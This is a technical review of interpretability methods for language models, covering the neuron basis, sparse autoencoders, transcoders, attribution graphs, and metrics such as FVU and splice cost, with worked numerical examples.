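An MLP block decomposes exactly into its neurons, each of which adds its activation times a fixed vector to the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) uses this fact to treat neurons as ready-made tools for steering a model. For years, much of the field thought superposition made this decomposition useless for explanation and turned to methods such as sparse autoencoders.

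In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was a mistake. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find some of the original evidence for superposition in InceptionV1, an early image classifier. One famous neuron responded to both cats and cars. Cammarata now thinks it detected a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had been easy to interpret, but 99–100% of them were after Cammarata retrained the network with standard improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and data the same.

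For language models, Cammarata's main evidence is a preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B. It treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". About 90% of poles had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. Many apparent mixtures turned out to be extensions of an earlier meaning. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself".

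Cammarata acknowledges that these percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the audit includes. The Titanic neuron, for example, also responds weakly to steam engines and stories about other voyages. A researcher could describe this as one broad job or several related ones.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested the idea in more detail on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few specialised MLP blocks called experts. For each token they set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero, and the prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Using only the description, a judge model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers deleted a neuron and replaced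 its strong activations with ones simulated from the description, they repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

Telling the passages that most strongly activate a neuron from random text is an easy test, since a vague description such as "shipping" would often be enough to pass it. The simulation is a harder test, and it leaves about a quarter of the repairable damage unexplained even though it covers only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues also say that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

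Other groups have found independent support for parts of the argument. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to the output at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Part 2 found that neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search did, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples.

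In a quantitative reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models has to keep per token if the loss may rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if every neuron had a perfect one-line label, explaining a single token in the largest model would take hundreds of thousands of lines. The reply also points out that Tigges and colleagues left untouched the expert that processes every token. With that expert included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%.

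Several researchers doubt that the essay changes much. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but not a significant update. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that more than 99.99% of what happens inside leading models is still not understood. That figure doesn't directly contradict Cammarata's 90%, because someone can know what most neurons respond to and still not know how hundreds of thousands of them combine to produce an answer.

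A label can also miss what a neuron does. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the word "John", both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The automatic description of when this neuron activates doesn't mention John. A reader who relied on that description would misunderstand the neuron's role, even though the neuron adds exactly its activation times its fixed vector to the stream.

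testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, recalls that one purpose of this research is to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and notes that nobody has shown whether the methods work on commercial models with unpublished architectures. On an unfamiliar input, the neurons' contributions would still add up exactly to the output of each MLP block. Labels written from ordinary text come with no such guarantee.

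## Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and the part they leave out

When neurons are too hard to interpret, for reasons such as superposition, researchers often train a second network to find units that are easier to interpret. This network is sparse, meaning that only a few of its units are active at a time. It reproduces the original activations only approximately, so every explanation built on it leaves something out.

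### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) turns an activation vector into a short list of features with strengths, then rebuilds the vector from that list. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, which released more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, give the two steps as

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

The first line is the encoder, which computes one strength per feature. The function σ sets most of these strengths to zero. The second line is the decoder. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and the decoder adds up these directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength. An SAE has many more features than the activation has dimensions.

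Suppose an SAE has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, −1). To keep things simple, its encoder measures an activation along the same three directions, and all biases are zero. For the activation (4, 3), the encoder gets 4 for the first feature, 4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.8 for the second and −3 for the third. If σ keeps only the largest value, the strengths are (0, 4.8, 0), and the decoder returns 4.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.88, 3.84). The reconstruction error, or residual, is

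(4, 3) − (2.88, 3.84) = (1.12, −0.84),

which has a squared length of 1.96.

SAEs use three main rules to limit the number of active features:

- The L1 rule uses ReLU for σ and adds a penalty to the training loss that is proportional to the sum of the strengths.
- TopK keeps the K largest values and sets the rest to zero. The example uses TopK with K = 1.
- JumpReLU gives each feature its own threshold, which it learns in training. Values above the threshold stay as they are, and the rest become zero.

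Lieberum and colleagues use JumpReLU and train with the loss

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features).

In the example, strengths of 1.75 and 3.75 for the first two features would rebuild (4, 3) exactly, with a loss of 2λ. Using the single feature gives a loss of 1.96 + λ. If λ is above 1.96, the single feature has the lower loss, even though it leaves a residual.

The L1 rule also causes another kind of error, called shrinkage. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the reasons for the newer rules. For example, the activation (3, 4) is 5 times the direction (0.6, 0.8). With a penalty of 2 per unit of strength, the loss at strength s is (5 − s)² + 2s. The loss is 10 at the correct strength of 5, but it is lowest at a strength of 4, where it is 9, so training lowers the strength to 4. The SAE then has the right feature at too low a strength, which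 leaves a residual of (0.6, 0.8).

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders assume that features are directions, that only a few are active at once, and that their contributions add. Lieberum and colleagues cite evidence that this describes "a significant fraction" of a language model's activations, which is weaker than claiming it describes all of them. Numbers may be an exception, since some researchers have found evidence that language models arrange them along a helix and add them using trigonometry. A list of separate directions can approximate the helix piece by piece, but someone reading the list may not notice that the pieces form a curve.

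### From representation to computation

An SAE rebuilds the same vector it receives. A transcoder has the same kind of encoder and decoder, but it receives the input of an MLP block and has to predict the block's output. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, write the two aims side by side, with h for the vector each network receives:

SAE(h) ≈ h

TC(h) ≈ MLP(h).

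Transcoders make it easier to follow a computation from one feature to the next. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) that an SAE feature is typically a combination of many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Tracing how a feature before an MLP block affects a feature after it would require following all those neurons. A transcoder replaces the whole block, so each active feature adds a fixed vector, multiplied by the feature's strength, to the block's output.

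This convenience carries a risk that Olah thinks researchers underestimated at the time. If an SAE's features are readable and rebuild the activations well, they validly describe what the activations contain, even if they don't help explain the computation. A transcoder is meant to describe the computation itself, and it can predict the right output by the wrong route, as Olah's memorising feature did. This risk is limited because each transcoder replaces a single step and is trained on the original model's activations before and after it. Similarly, if the memory of two sorting programs had to match after every step, they would probably be using the same algorithm.

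### The replacement model

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built a stand-in for a whole language model out of cross-layer transcoders. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If xₗ is the residual stream at layer l, and Eₗ and Dₖₗ are learned matrices, the feature strengths aₗ and the predicted MLP output ŷₗ are

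aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗxₗ)

ŷₗ = Σₖ Dₖₗaₖ, with k running from 1 to l.

Training minimises the squared error of ŷₗ over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty that levels off as a feature's activation grows. The penalty therefore depends mostly on how many features are active, and it shrinks their activations less than an L1 penalty would.

Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model, and with up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from their company, Anthropic. The largest versions averaged 88 active features per token for the research model and 235 for Haiku. The features scored better on their measures of reconstruction and interpretability than the model's own neurons with weak activations set to zero. But Arora and colleagues later found that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, so how neurons compare with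 learned features seems to depend on the method.

Swapping every MLP block for its transcoder reconstruction gives the replacement model. On a varied set of prompts, the best replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original 50% of the time. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement would probably be higher on ordinary text, which has many easy tokens. Still, a model that disagrees this often can't replace the original. Errors also build up from layer to layer, because the earlier transcoders distort the activations that the later ones receive, and the later ones weren't trained on distorted activations.

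### Exact by construction

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues turn the replacement model into a local replacement model. They fix the attention weights and normalisation divisors at the original model's values for that prompt, as Golden's method does, and add the transcoders' reconstruction error back at every layer and token. The local model has exactly the same activations and outputs as the original. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* describes this error correction as preserving the original MLP outputs.

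This match is no evidence that the features are any good. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* writes an activation a as

a = Σᵢ xᵢdᵢ + ε,

where the xᵢ are feature strengths, the dᵢ are their directions and ε is the error. Since ε is by definition whatever the features miss, the equation holds for any features at all. With random directions it is still true. With no features it becomes a = ε, an exact decomposition that explains nothing. The term Δ made the weight decomposition in the previous section exact in the same way.

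We can therefore judge a local replacement model by how much of its result passes through the error terms, which we can estimate with attribution graphs.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph has a node for each token embedding in the prompt, each active feature, each likely next token and each error term. An edge from feature s to feature t has the weight

A = aₛ × wₛₜ,

where aₛ is the strength of s and wₛₜ is the effect of one unit of s on the input to t. Because attention and normalisation are fixed, these effects are linear, and the edges into a feature add up exactly to its value before JumpReLU. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so nobody can trace them back to the prompt.

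*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses such graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph has a path from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features and on to "Austin", as well as a shortcut from "Dallas" straight to "Austin". To test the longer path in the original model, the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento".

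The complete graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. To prune it, Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by their total influence on the output, through all paths, and keep just enough of the top ones to account for a chosen share of that influence. They then prune the edges in a similar way. The table gives their results for a prompt in which the model completes an acronym. Completeness, defined below, treats the pruned nodes as errors.

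| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

People also simplify the pruned graph by hand, grouping features with similar roles into "supernodes". The grouping is necessary because individual features are often too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature active on all of them. The final diagram is therefore much less complete than the graph it came from, and Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not score these diagrams.

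### How much runs through the error nodes

Ameisen and colleagues score graphs in two ways, and *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines both clearly. Completeness is the average share of a node's input that comes from features or embeddings rather than error nodes, weighted by each node's influence. The replacement score is the fraction of influence on the output that starts at the prompt rather than at an error node. For both scores, the edge weights into each node are first made positive and scaled to add up to 1.

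Suppose the score for "Austin" receives 8 from a "Texas" feature and 2 from an error node, and the "Texas" feature receives 3 from the embedding of "Dallas" and 3 from another error node. After scaling, the edges into "Austin" are 0.8 and 0.2, and those into "Texas" are 0.5 and 0.5. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, since only this share leads back to the prompt. For completeness, "Austin" has a weight of 1 and "Texas" a weight of 0.8, which gives

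(1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.8) ≈ 0.67.

Completeness is higher because it gives credit for the step from "Texas" to "Austin" even though half of the input to "Texas" is unexplained.

For the phrase "Examiner interviews are available via telephone", the graph from the 18-layer model had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With per-layer transcoders, whose features each write to only one layer, completeness was almost the same, at 0.78, but the replacement score fell to 0.37. Longer paths probably explain most of the drop. Ameisen and colleagues give an average path length of 2.3 steps for a cross-layer graph and 3.7 for a per-layer one. If every step had an 80% chance of avoiding error nodes, a path of 2.3 steps would avoid them about 60% of the time, and one of 3.7 steps about 44%.

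Shorter paths can also omit steps in the model's computation. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contains a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features that activate one another, along with "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features that reinforce each other. The cross-layer graph collapses the chain into features in the first layer. If the original model does reinforce the two concepts layer by layer, the cross-layer graph is less faithful in this respect, despite its better score.

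Other groups have since repeated the method on open models. In a joint project, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode also found that cross-layer transcoders generally scored better. They then trained one set of GPT-2 transcoders further to bring the full replacement model's predictions closer to the original's. The predictions did get closer, but the features did not explain more. The divergence between the two models fell from 0.33 to 0.20, while the replacement score also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

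More recent scores are higher. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. These are small models and the prompts differ, so the figures don't show how much the method has improved for a model like Haiku. Some newer graphs can't be scored this way. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to a Gemma 3 model that also accepts images, but its graphs have nodes only for embeddings, features and outputs. Without error nodes, they don't show how much of a feature's input is missing.

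Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes SAE features as useful for monitoring transcripts and building attribution graphs, but even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or exact wording. Anthropic's researchers averaged the residual stream over each turn of the conversation and trained an SAE on the averages. A judge model chose the resulting features as a full description of a turn 77% of the time. However, they identified the right turn from a set of ten with only 74% accuracy, compared with 95% for ordinary features.

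Averaging activations across tokens changes what the SAE explains. Two tokens with activations (4, 0) and (0, 4) have the same average as two tokens with (2, 2) each, so even a perfect reconstruction of the average does not explain the individual tokens. In attribution graphs built from these turn-level features, both scores rose as conversations got longer. The cause is not yet known, but one hypothesis is that token embeddings account for a smaller share of the influence.

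### Prompts that yield no useful graph

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe their published examples as success cases, and say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Sometimes a graph fails to explain a model's behavior because of its error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware, written with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had activated the refusal features. The transcoder's training data probably contained few prompts like this. This is a problem for using these graphs to investigate attacks, since attackers often write unusual prompts on purpose.

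In other cases the missing part is in the attention weights. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the prediction, but it doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it came after "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt but doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct.

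Neither score reflects this omission, because both count the influence of error nodes, and the fixed attention weights are not error nodes. A graph could therefore have a perfect score and still leave out the step that decided the answer. Graphs also leave out features that stayed off, although their inactivity can matter. In Haiku, features for "can't answer" are on by default when someone asks a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. Explaining why the model made up an answer requires knowing why the "can't answer" features were off.

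### Why the correction does not carry over

The errors in a local replacement model are fixed values from one run of the original model. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same construction, states that the local model matches the original only on the given input.

Suppose a transcoder imitates the small network that computes |x₁ − x₂| with a single feature, ReLU(x₁ − x₂). On (3, 1) it gives 2, which is correct. On (1, 3) it gives 0 and the network gives 2, so the error is 2, and adding it back makes the output exact. If we keep this correction of 2 fixed and change the input to (1, 4), the corrected transcoder still gives 2, while the network gives 3. On (3, 1), the corrected transcoder gives 4 instead of 2.

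The correction fails because the error varies with the input. Here the error is ReLU(x₂ − x₁), the neuron that the transcoder left out, and a single number can't replace it. Predicting the error on every input would require explaining that neuron, which the correction doesn't do.

When researchers test a graph by changing something inside the model, the original would produce new errors, but the local model keeps the old ones. Ameisen and colleagues made matching changes in both models, also holding the original's attention weights fixed, and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the agreement got much worse over further layers. They suspect the fixed normalisation divisors are one reason the sizes of the effects diverge.

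The graphs did better at ranking how strongly features influence one another. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. Part of this agreement may come from the test itself, because Ameisen and colleagues' intervention method almost guarantees that a feature's direct effects will match the graph. The later, indirect effects are a more informative test.

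As Ladner and Althoff argue, a separate correction for each input is also a poor substitute for a mechanism, because the aim was to find one that works across inputs. They tested how well the features carry over by rewording sentences and comparing the 20 strongest features before and after. In the least favourable cases they found, replacing one word with a synonym left an average of roughly 17 of the 20 in place for a Gemma 2 SAE, but only about 11 for a GPT-2 SAE. Some of this change comes from the model rather than the SAE. GPT-2's next-token prediction changed for 21% of these one-word substitutions, and a faithful explanation should change when the model's computation does.

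## How to weigh reconstruction error

In the previous section, an SAE rebuilt the activation (4, 3) with a squared error of 1.96. Whether that error is large depends on how large the activations usually are and on how the rest of the model uses the missing part. Researchers commonly measure such errors in three ways, and an SAE can score very well on one measure and poorly on another.

### FVU, splice cost and loss recovered

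The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares the SAE's squared error with the error of always guessing the average activation, x̄:

FVU = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖².

A perfect reconstruction has a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of 0, and always guessing the mean activation gives an FVU of 1. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 25 from their mean, an average squared error of 1.96 gives an FVU of 1.96/25, or about 0.078. Many papers report the complement, here 92.2%, as the variance explained.

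The other two measures depend on what the rest of the model does with the reconstruction. A language model's prediction loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The unit is the nat. The splice cost is the rise in average loss when researchers replace the activations at one place in the model with their reconstructions. Loss recovered compares this rise with the damage from setting the same activations to zero. *ProtSAE* (2025), which applies SAEs to protein models, gives the standard formula, in which CE is the average loss:

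loss recovered = 1 − (CE(SAE) − CE(original)) / (CE(zeros) − CE(original)).

Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, a page of test results for one of the Gemma Scope SAEs, lists a loss of 2.94 for the original model, 3.05 with the SAE and 12.44 with the activations ablated. The SAE therefore raises the loss by 0.11 nats, compared with 9.50 for ablation, so the loss recovered is 1 − 0.11/9.50, or about 0.99.

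An SAE that did far more damage could still score well. With a splice cost of 0.95 nats, loss recovered would be 0.90, even though the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token would have fallen by 61%. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, object to the measure because setting the residual stream to zero does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison. Researchers still report the measure, for example in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

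SAEs with similar FVUs can also have different splice costs. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Raising the target number of active features from 80 to 160 barely changed the FVU but generally lowered the splice cost. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, found similar FVUs for attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream of Gemma 3 models, but consistently higher splice costs in the residual stream. One likely reason is that a reconstructed residual stream replaces everything the earlier layers have written, while a reconstructed MLP output replaces a single addition to it. This can't be the whole explanation, because in Qwen3-1.7B the SAEs for attention outputs did worst.

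### When one direction holds nearly all the variance

Some of a language model's activation values are far larger than normal on a few tokens, often including the first in a text. These massive activations draw attention weight to the tokens that carry them. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show that massive activations also distort the usual scores for SAEs. Variance depends on squared distances, so a few enormous values can put most of the variance along one direction, the first principal component (PC1). In the middle layers of the ten models they studied, PC1 accounted for about 70% to 99.9% of the variance.

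To see the effect on FVU, we can split each error into a part along PC1 and a part at right angles to it. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared lengths of the two parts add up to the squared length of the whole error, and the variance of the activations splits in the same way. If w is PC1's share of the variance, then

FVU_total = w · FVU_PC1 + (1 − w) · FVU_content,

where "content" means everything outside PC1. The SAEs rebuilt PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero and

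FVU_content ≈ FVU_total / (1 − w).

Suppose activations have two coordinates, with variances of 99 and 1. Then w is 0.99 and the factor 1/(1 − w) is 100. An SAE that reconstructs the first coordinate perfectly and always outputs the mean for the second has a total FVU of only 0.01, even though it explains none of the variance in the second coordinate. If later layers use only that coordinate, the reconstruction has lost all the information they use.

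In Qwen-2.5-7B the factor is about 890. Delisle and Tan's SAEs explained 99.96% of the variance in this model but left 33% of the content variance unexplained. The table gives results for five of their models.

| Model | PC1's share of variance | Total FVU | Content FVU | Splice cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.89% | 0.0004 | 0.330 | 0.115 |
| GPT-2 | 96.85% | 0.0044 | 0.141 | 0.081 |
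| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.74% | 0.0083 | 0.255 | 0.089 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.50% | 0.0128 | 0.284 | 0.238 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.29% | 0.0667 | 0.217 | 0.080 |

Neither total FVU nor content FVU is a reliable guide to splice cost. The Gemma SAE's total FVU is 180 times the Qwen SAE's, yet the Qwen SAE's splice cost is 44% higher. Content FVU ranks these two SAEs in the same order as splice cost, but it fails on other pairs. GPT-2 and Gemma-2-9B have almost the same splice cost with quite different content FVU, and the Pythia SAE has twice the splice cost of the Qwen SAE with a lower content FVU. Like total FVU, content FVU is an average weighted by variance, but over fewer directions.

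*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reports that SAEs on the instruction-tuned version of Qwen-2.5-7B explain up to 99.96% of the variance (an R² of 0.9996). If PC1 is as dominant in that model, the SAEs could score this high and still have a large content error.

Many published scores are less misleading. Delisle and Tan also tested SAEs released by other groups. Content FVU was typically 1.02 to 1.05 times total FVU for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, and 2.1 times for Gemma Scope 2. For Qwen Scope it was 99 times, but removing the roughly 0.8% of activations with extreme sizes reduced this to about 1.03. Qwen Scope's developers had excluded such activations from training, so the high ratio comes from inputs the SAEs had not learned to reconstruct. Readers therefore need to know how an evaluation treated these activations to interpret its FVU.

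### Important features that do not recur

To find the features that matter most, researchers often set each one to zero and measure how much the loss rises. Delisle and Tan trained several SAEs on the same activations with different random seeds and checked whether the most important features recurred across runs. They counted a feature as recurring if another run had a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it in direction. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features did not recur in another run, whereas about 27 of 50 randomly chosen features would fail to recur.

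This happens because an SAE can rebuild PC1 in many ways. Suppose PC1 is the first of three coordinates and the activation is (12, 0, 0). A single feature along (1, 0, 0) can rebuild the activation at a strength of 12. Two features along (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0), each at a strength of 10, rebuild it just as well, because their second coordinates cancel. Another run might learn (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8), which each have a cosine similarity of only 0.36 with either feature in the first pair. All these solutions score equally well in TopK training if they stay within the limit on active features.

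If we set one feature of the first pair to zero, the reconstruction becomes (6, −8, 0). Half of the PC1 value is missing, and the second coordinate is −8 instead of the activation's 0. The loss rises sharply, so the feature looks important, but it is only half of an arbitrary split. In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and two Pythia models, removing only the part of each feature outside PC1 caused 88–100% of the damage from removing the whole feature.

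An L1 penalty, which penalises the sum of the strengths, should favour the single feature, since its strength is 12 and the strengths of either pair add up to 20. When Delisle and Tan added this penalty for GPT-2, the share of the top 50 that recurred across runs rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction error. The arithmetic explains only part of this improvement, because most of the top 50 still pointed partly along PC1. Newer SAEs don't use the L1 penalty because it shrinks feature strengths.

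Their main remedy, called bypass, subtracts the PC1 component from the activations, trains the SAE on what remains, and adds the component back to the SAE's output. The share of the top 50 that recurred rose from 5.5% to 73% in GPT-2 and from 6% to 99.5% in Qwen-2.5-7B. In Qwen, content error also fell by a third, and splice cost fell from 0.115 to 0.065 nats. Qwen's standard SAE had been using about 63 of its 64 active features on directions aligned with PC1 for tokens with massive activations. In the other models with measured splice costs, content error fell by less than 5% and splice cost by less than 11%. Bypass leaves PC1 unexplained, but PC1 is only one number per token.

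The figure of 47 out of 50 also depends on how researchers remove a feature. Delisle and Tan tried replacing a feature's strength with other values it takes when active, instead of with zero. In GPT-2, 83% of the top 50 features then recurred even without bypass, but in Pythia-1.4B only 27.5% did. In the two Gemma models, 87% and 92% of the top features recurred even when the replacement value was zero.

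Across all features, not just the most important ones, only 44–68% recurred, with or without PC1. Paulo and Belrose had earlier found 30% in Llama 3 8B. An SAE's features may therefore be one of several ways to divide up the same activations, much as Méloux and colleagues found many valid explanations of one small network. Other researchers have found that the spaces spanned by the features recur more reliably than the features themselves. In the example, both pairs span a plane that contains PC1, even though their features don't match.

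### What the residual contains

If an SAE has no feature for the second coordinate and rebuilds (x₁, x₂) as (x₁, 0), its error is (0, x₂), which is a linear function of the activation. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for such errors in SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models by fitting a matrix to predict each error vector from the original activation. It predicted about half of the error overall, and between 15% and 72% for individual SAEs. A linear formula predicted the squared length of the error better, accounting for 70–95% of its variation.

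The predictable part shrinks as SAEs get wider, as expected if it consists partly of features that smaller SAEs have not learned. The other part, which Engels and colleagues call nonlinear error, stayed roughly constant in middle layers across SAEs whose widths differed by orders of magnitude, as long as the number of active features stayed the same. If this trend continues, making SAEs wider will never remove it. Allowing more active features reduces it but makes each explanation longer. In some other layers, the nonlinear error appeared to fall somewhat with width, though there were too few SAEs to be sure.

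Gao and colleagues had already seen a sign of this. Their formula for predicting an SAE's error from its size fit much better when it included a constant error that remains however large the SAE is. They suggested that activations might contain unstructured noise or some structure that is not a sparse sum of directions.

Engels and colleagues tested whether the nonlinear error consists of ordinary features by training a new SAE on each part of the error. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its features were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. These differences are modest, so some ordinary features may remain in the nonlinear part. Engels and colleagues also tried a better method for choosing feature strengths with the feature directions fixed, which reduced the total error by 3–5% but barely changed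 the nonlinear part. The abstract of the published version, *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, proposes that there is also "introduced error", which the SAE itself would create.

Both parts of the error affect the model. When Engels and colleagues added one part back to the reconstruction at a time, the loss improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part. Predicting an error also doesn't explain it. The matrix that predicts the error for Gemma 2 9B, whose activations have 3,584 dimensions, has 12.8 million entries.

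Larger SAEs tend to have their largest errors on the same tokens as smaller ones. If an SAE poorly reconstructs the passage an investigator cares about, a larger one will probably reduce the error but still reconstruct that passage worse than other passages.

### Is the error harmless noise?

In 2024, Gurnee compared SAE errors in GPT-2 small with random errors of the same length. The SAE errors changed the model's next-token probabilities much more, which suggests they are not harmless noise. Gurnee called them pathological.

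Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, confirmed the result but argued that the comparison was unfair. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, while Gurnee's random errors were equally likely to point in any direction. Suppose later layers use only ten of the 768 dimensions in GPT-2 small's residual stream. A random error would then have, on average, 1.3% of its squared length in those ten dimensions, while an error made of real features could lie entirely within them.

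They therefore built more realistic random errors by taking the difference between two activations unrelated to the token. In one version these were real activations, and in the other they were random vectors with the same variances and correlations. In many cases, both kinds of error changed the predictions about as much as SAE errors of the same length, although the comparison varied considerably between layers. In layer 6, SAE errors at several levels of sparsity had nearly the same effect as the new random errors.

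SAE errors in GPT-2 small are therefore mostly less strange than they first seemed, but they are still harmful. They disrupt the model about as much as the new baseline, which moves the activation the same distance in a direction along which real activations differ. That baseline is itself damaging, probably because those directions carry information that the model uses.

### Splice cost as lost training

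It is hard to tell how much worse a splice has made a model from the increase in loss in nats. In 2024, Gao and colleagues instead measured how much compute it would take to train a model with the same loss. When they inserted an SAE with 16 million features into OpenAI's GPT-4, the resulting loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same SAE had a loss recovered of 98.2%.

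A small increase in loss from splicing in a reconstruction can correspond to a lot of training compute, because each further reduction in loss takes more compute than the last. Suppose that doubling a model's training compute lowers its loss by 0.1 nats. The 0.115-nat increase in Qwen-2.5-7B then cancels 1.15 doublings, which leaves the equivalent of 45% of the compute. If each doubling lowered the loss by only 0.05 nats, the same increase would cancel 2.3 doublings and leave 20%. The same increase is therefore more serious in a model that is already near the limit of what training can achieve.

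Later SAE studies have generally reported nats instead, so the GPT-4 result is mainly of historical interest. Delisle and Tan found that replacing one layer's activations with a standard SAE's reconstructions raised the loss by 0.08 to 0.24 nats across nine models, or by 0.06 to 0.21 nats with PC1 bypassed. The 12% of training that Bushnaq and colleagues reported for their weight decomposition is only roughly comparable to the GPT-4 figure, because it measures progress within a single training run rather than the compute needed to train a separate model.

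The translation also considers only average loss. A model with an SAE inserted may lose one rare ability completely and keep all the others, while a model trained with less compute may be slightly worse at everything.

### Four ways to weigh an error

McDougall and colleagues write that researchers have no agreed measure of an SAE's quality, and they list how much reconstruction error matters in practice as an open problem. We can weigh an error by its size, by its effect on the model's output, by its effect on a particular behaviour, or by its worst case.

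The size of the error is the easiest property to measure, but it misleads when the directions with the most variance are not the ones that matter most to the model. In an experiment on Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan rescaled the activations before training so that different directions had more similar variances. Content error fell by 39%, but total error rose to 2.4 times its previous value, so anyone who looked only at total FVU would have rejected the change. Similarly, Lee and Heimersheim note that end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to preserve the model's predictions, generally have large reconstruction errors but little effect on the output.

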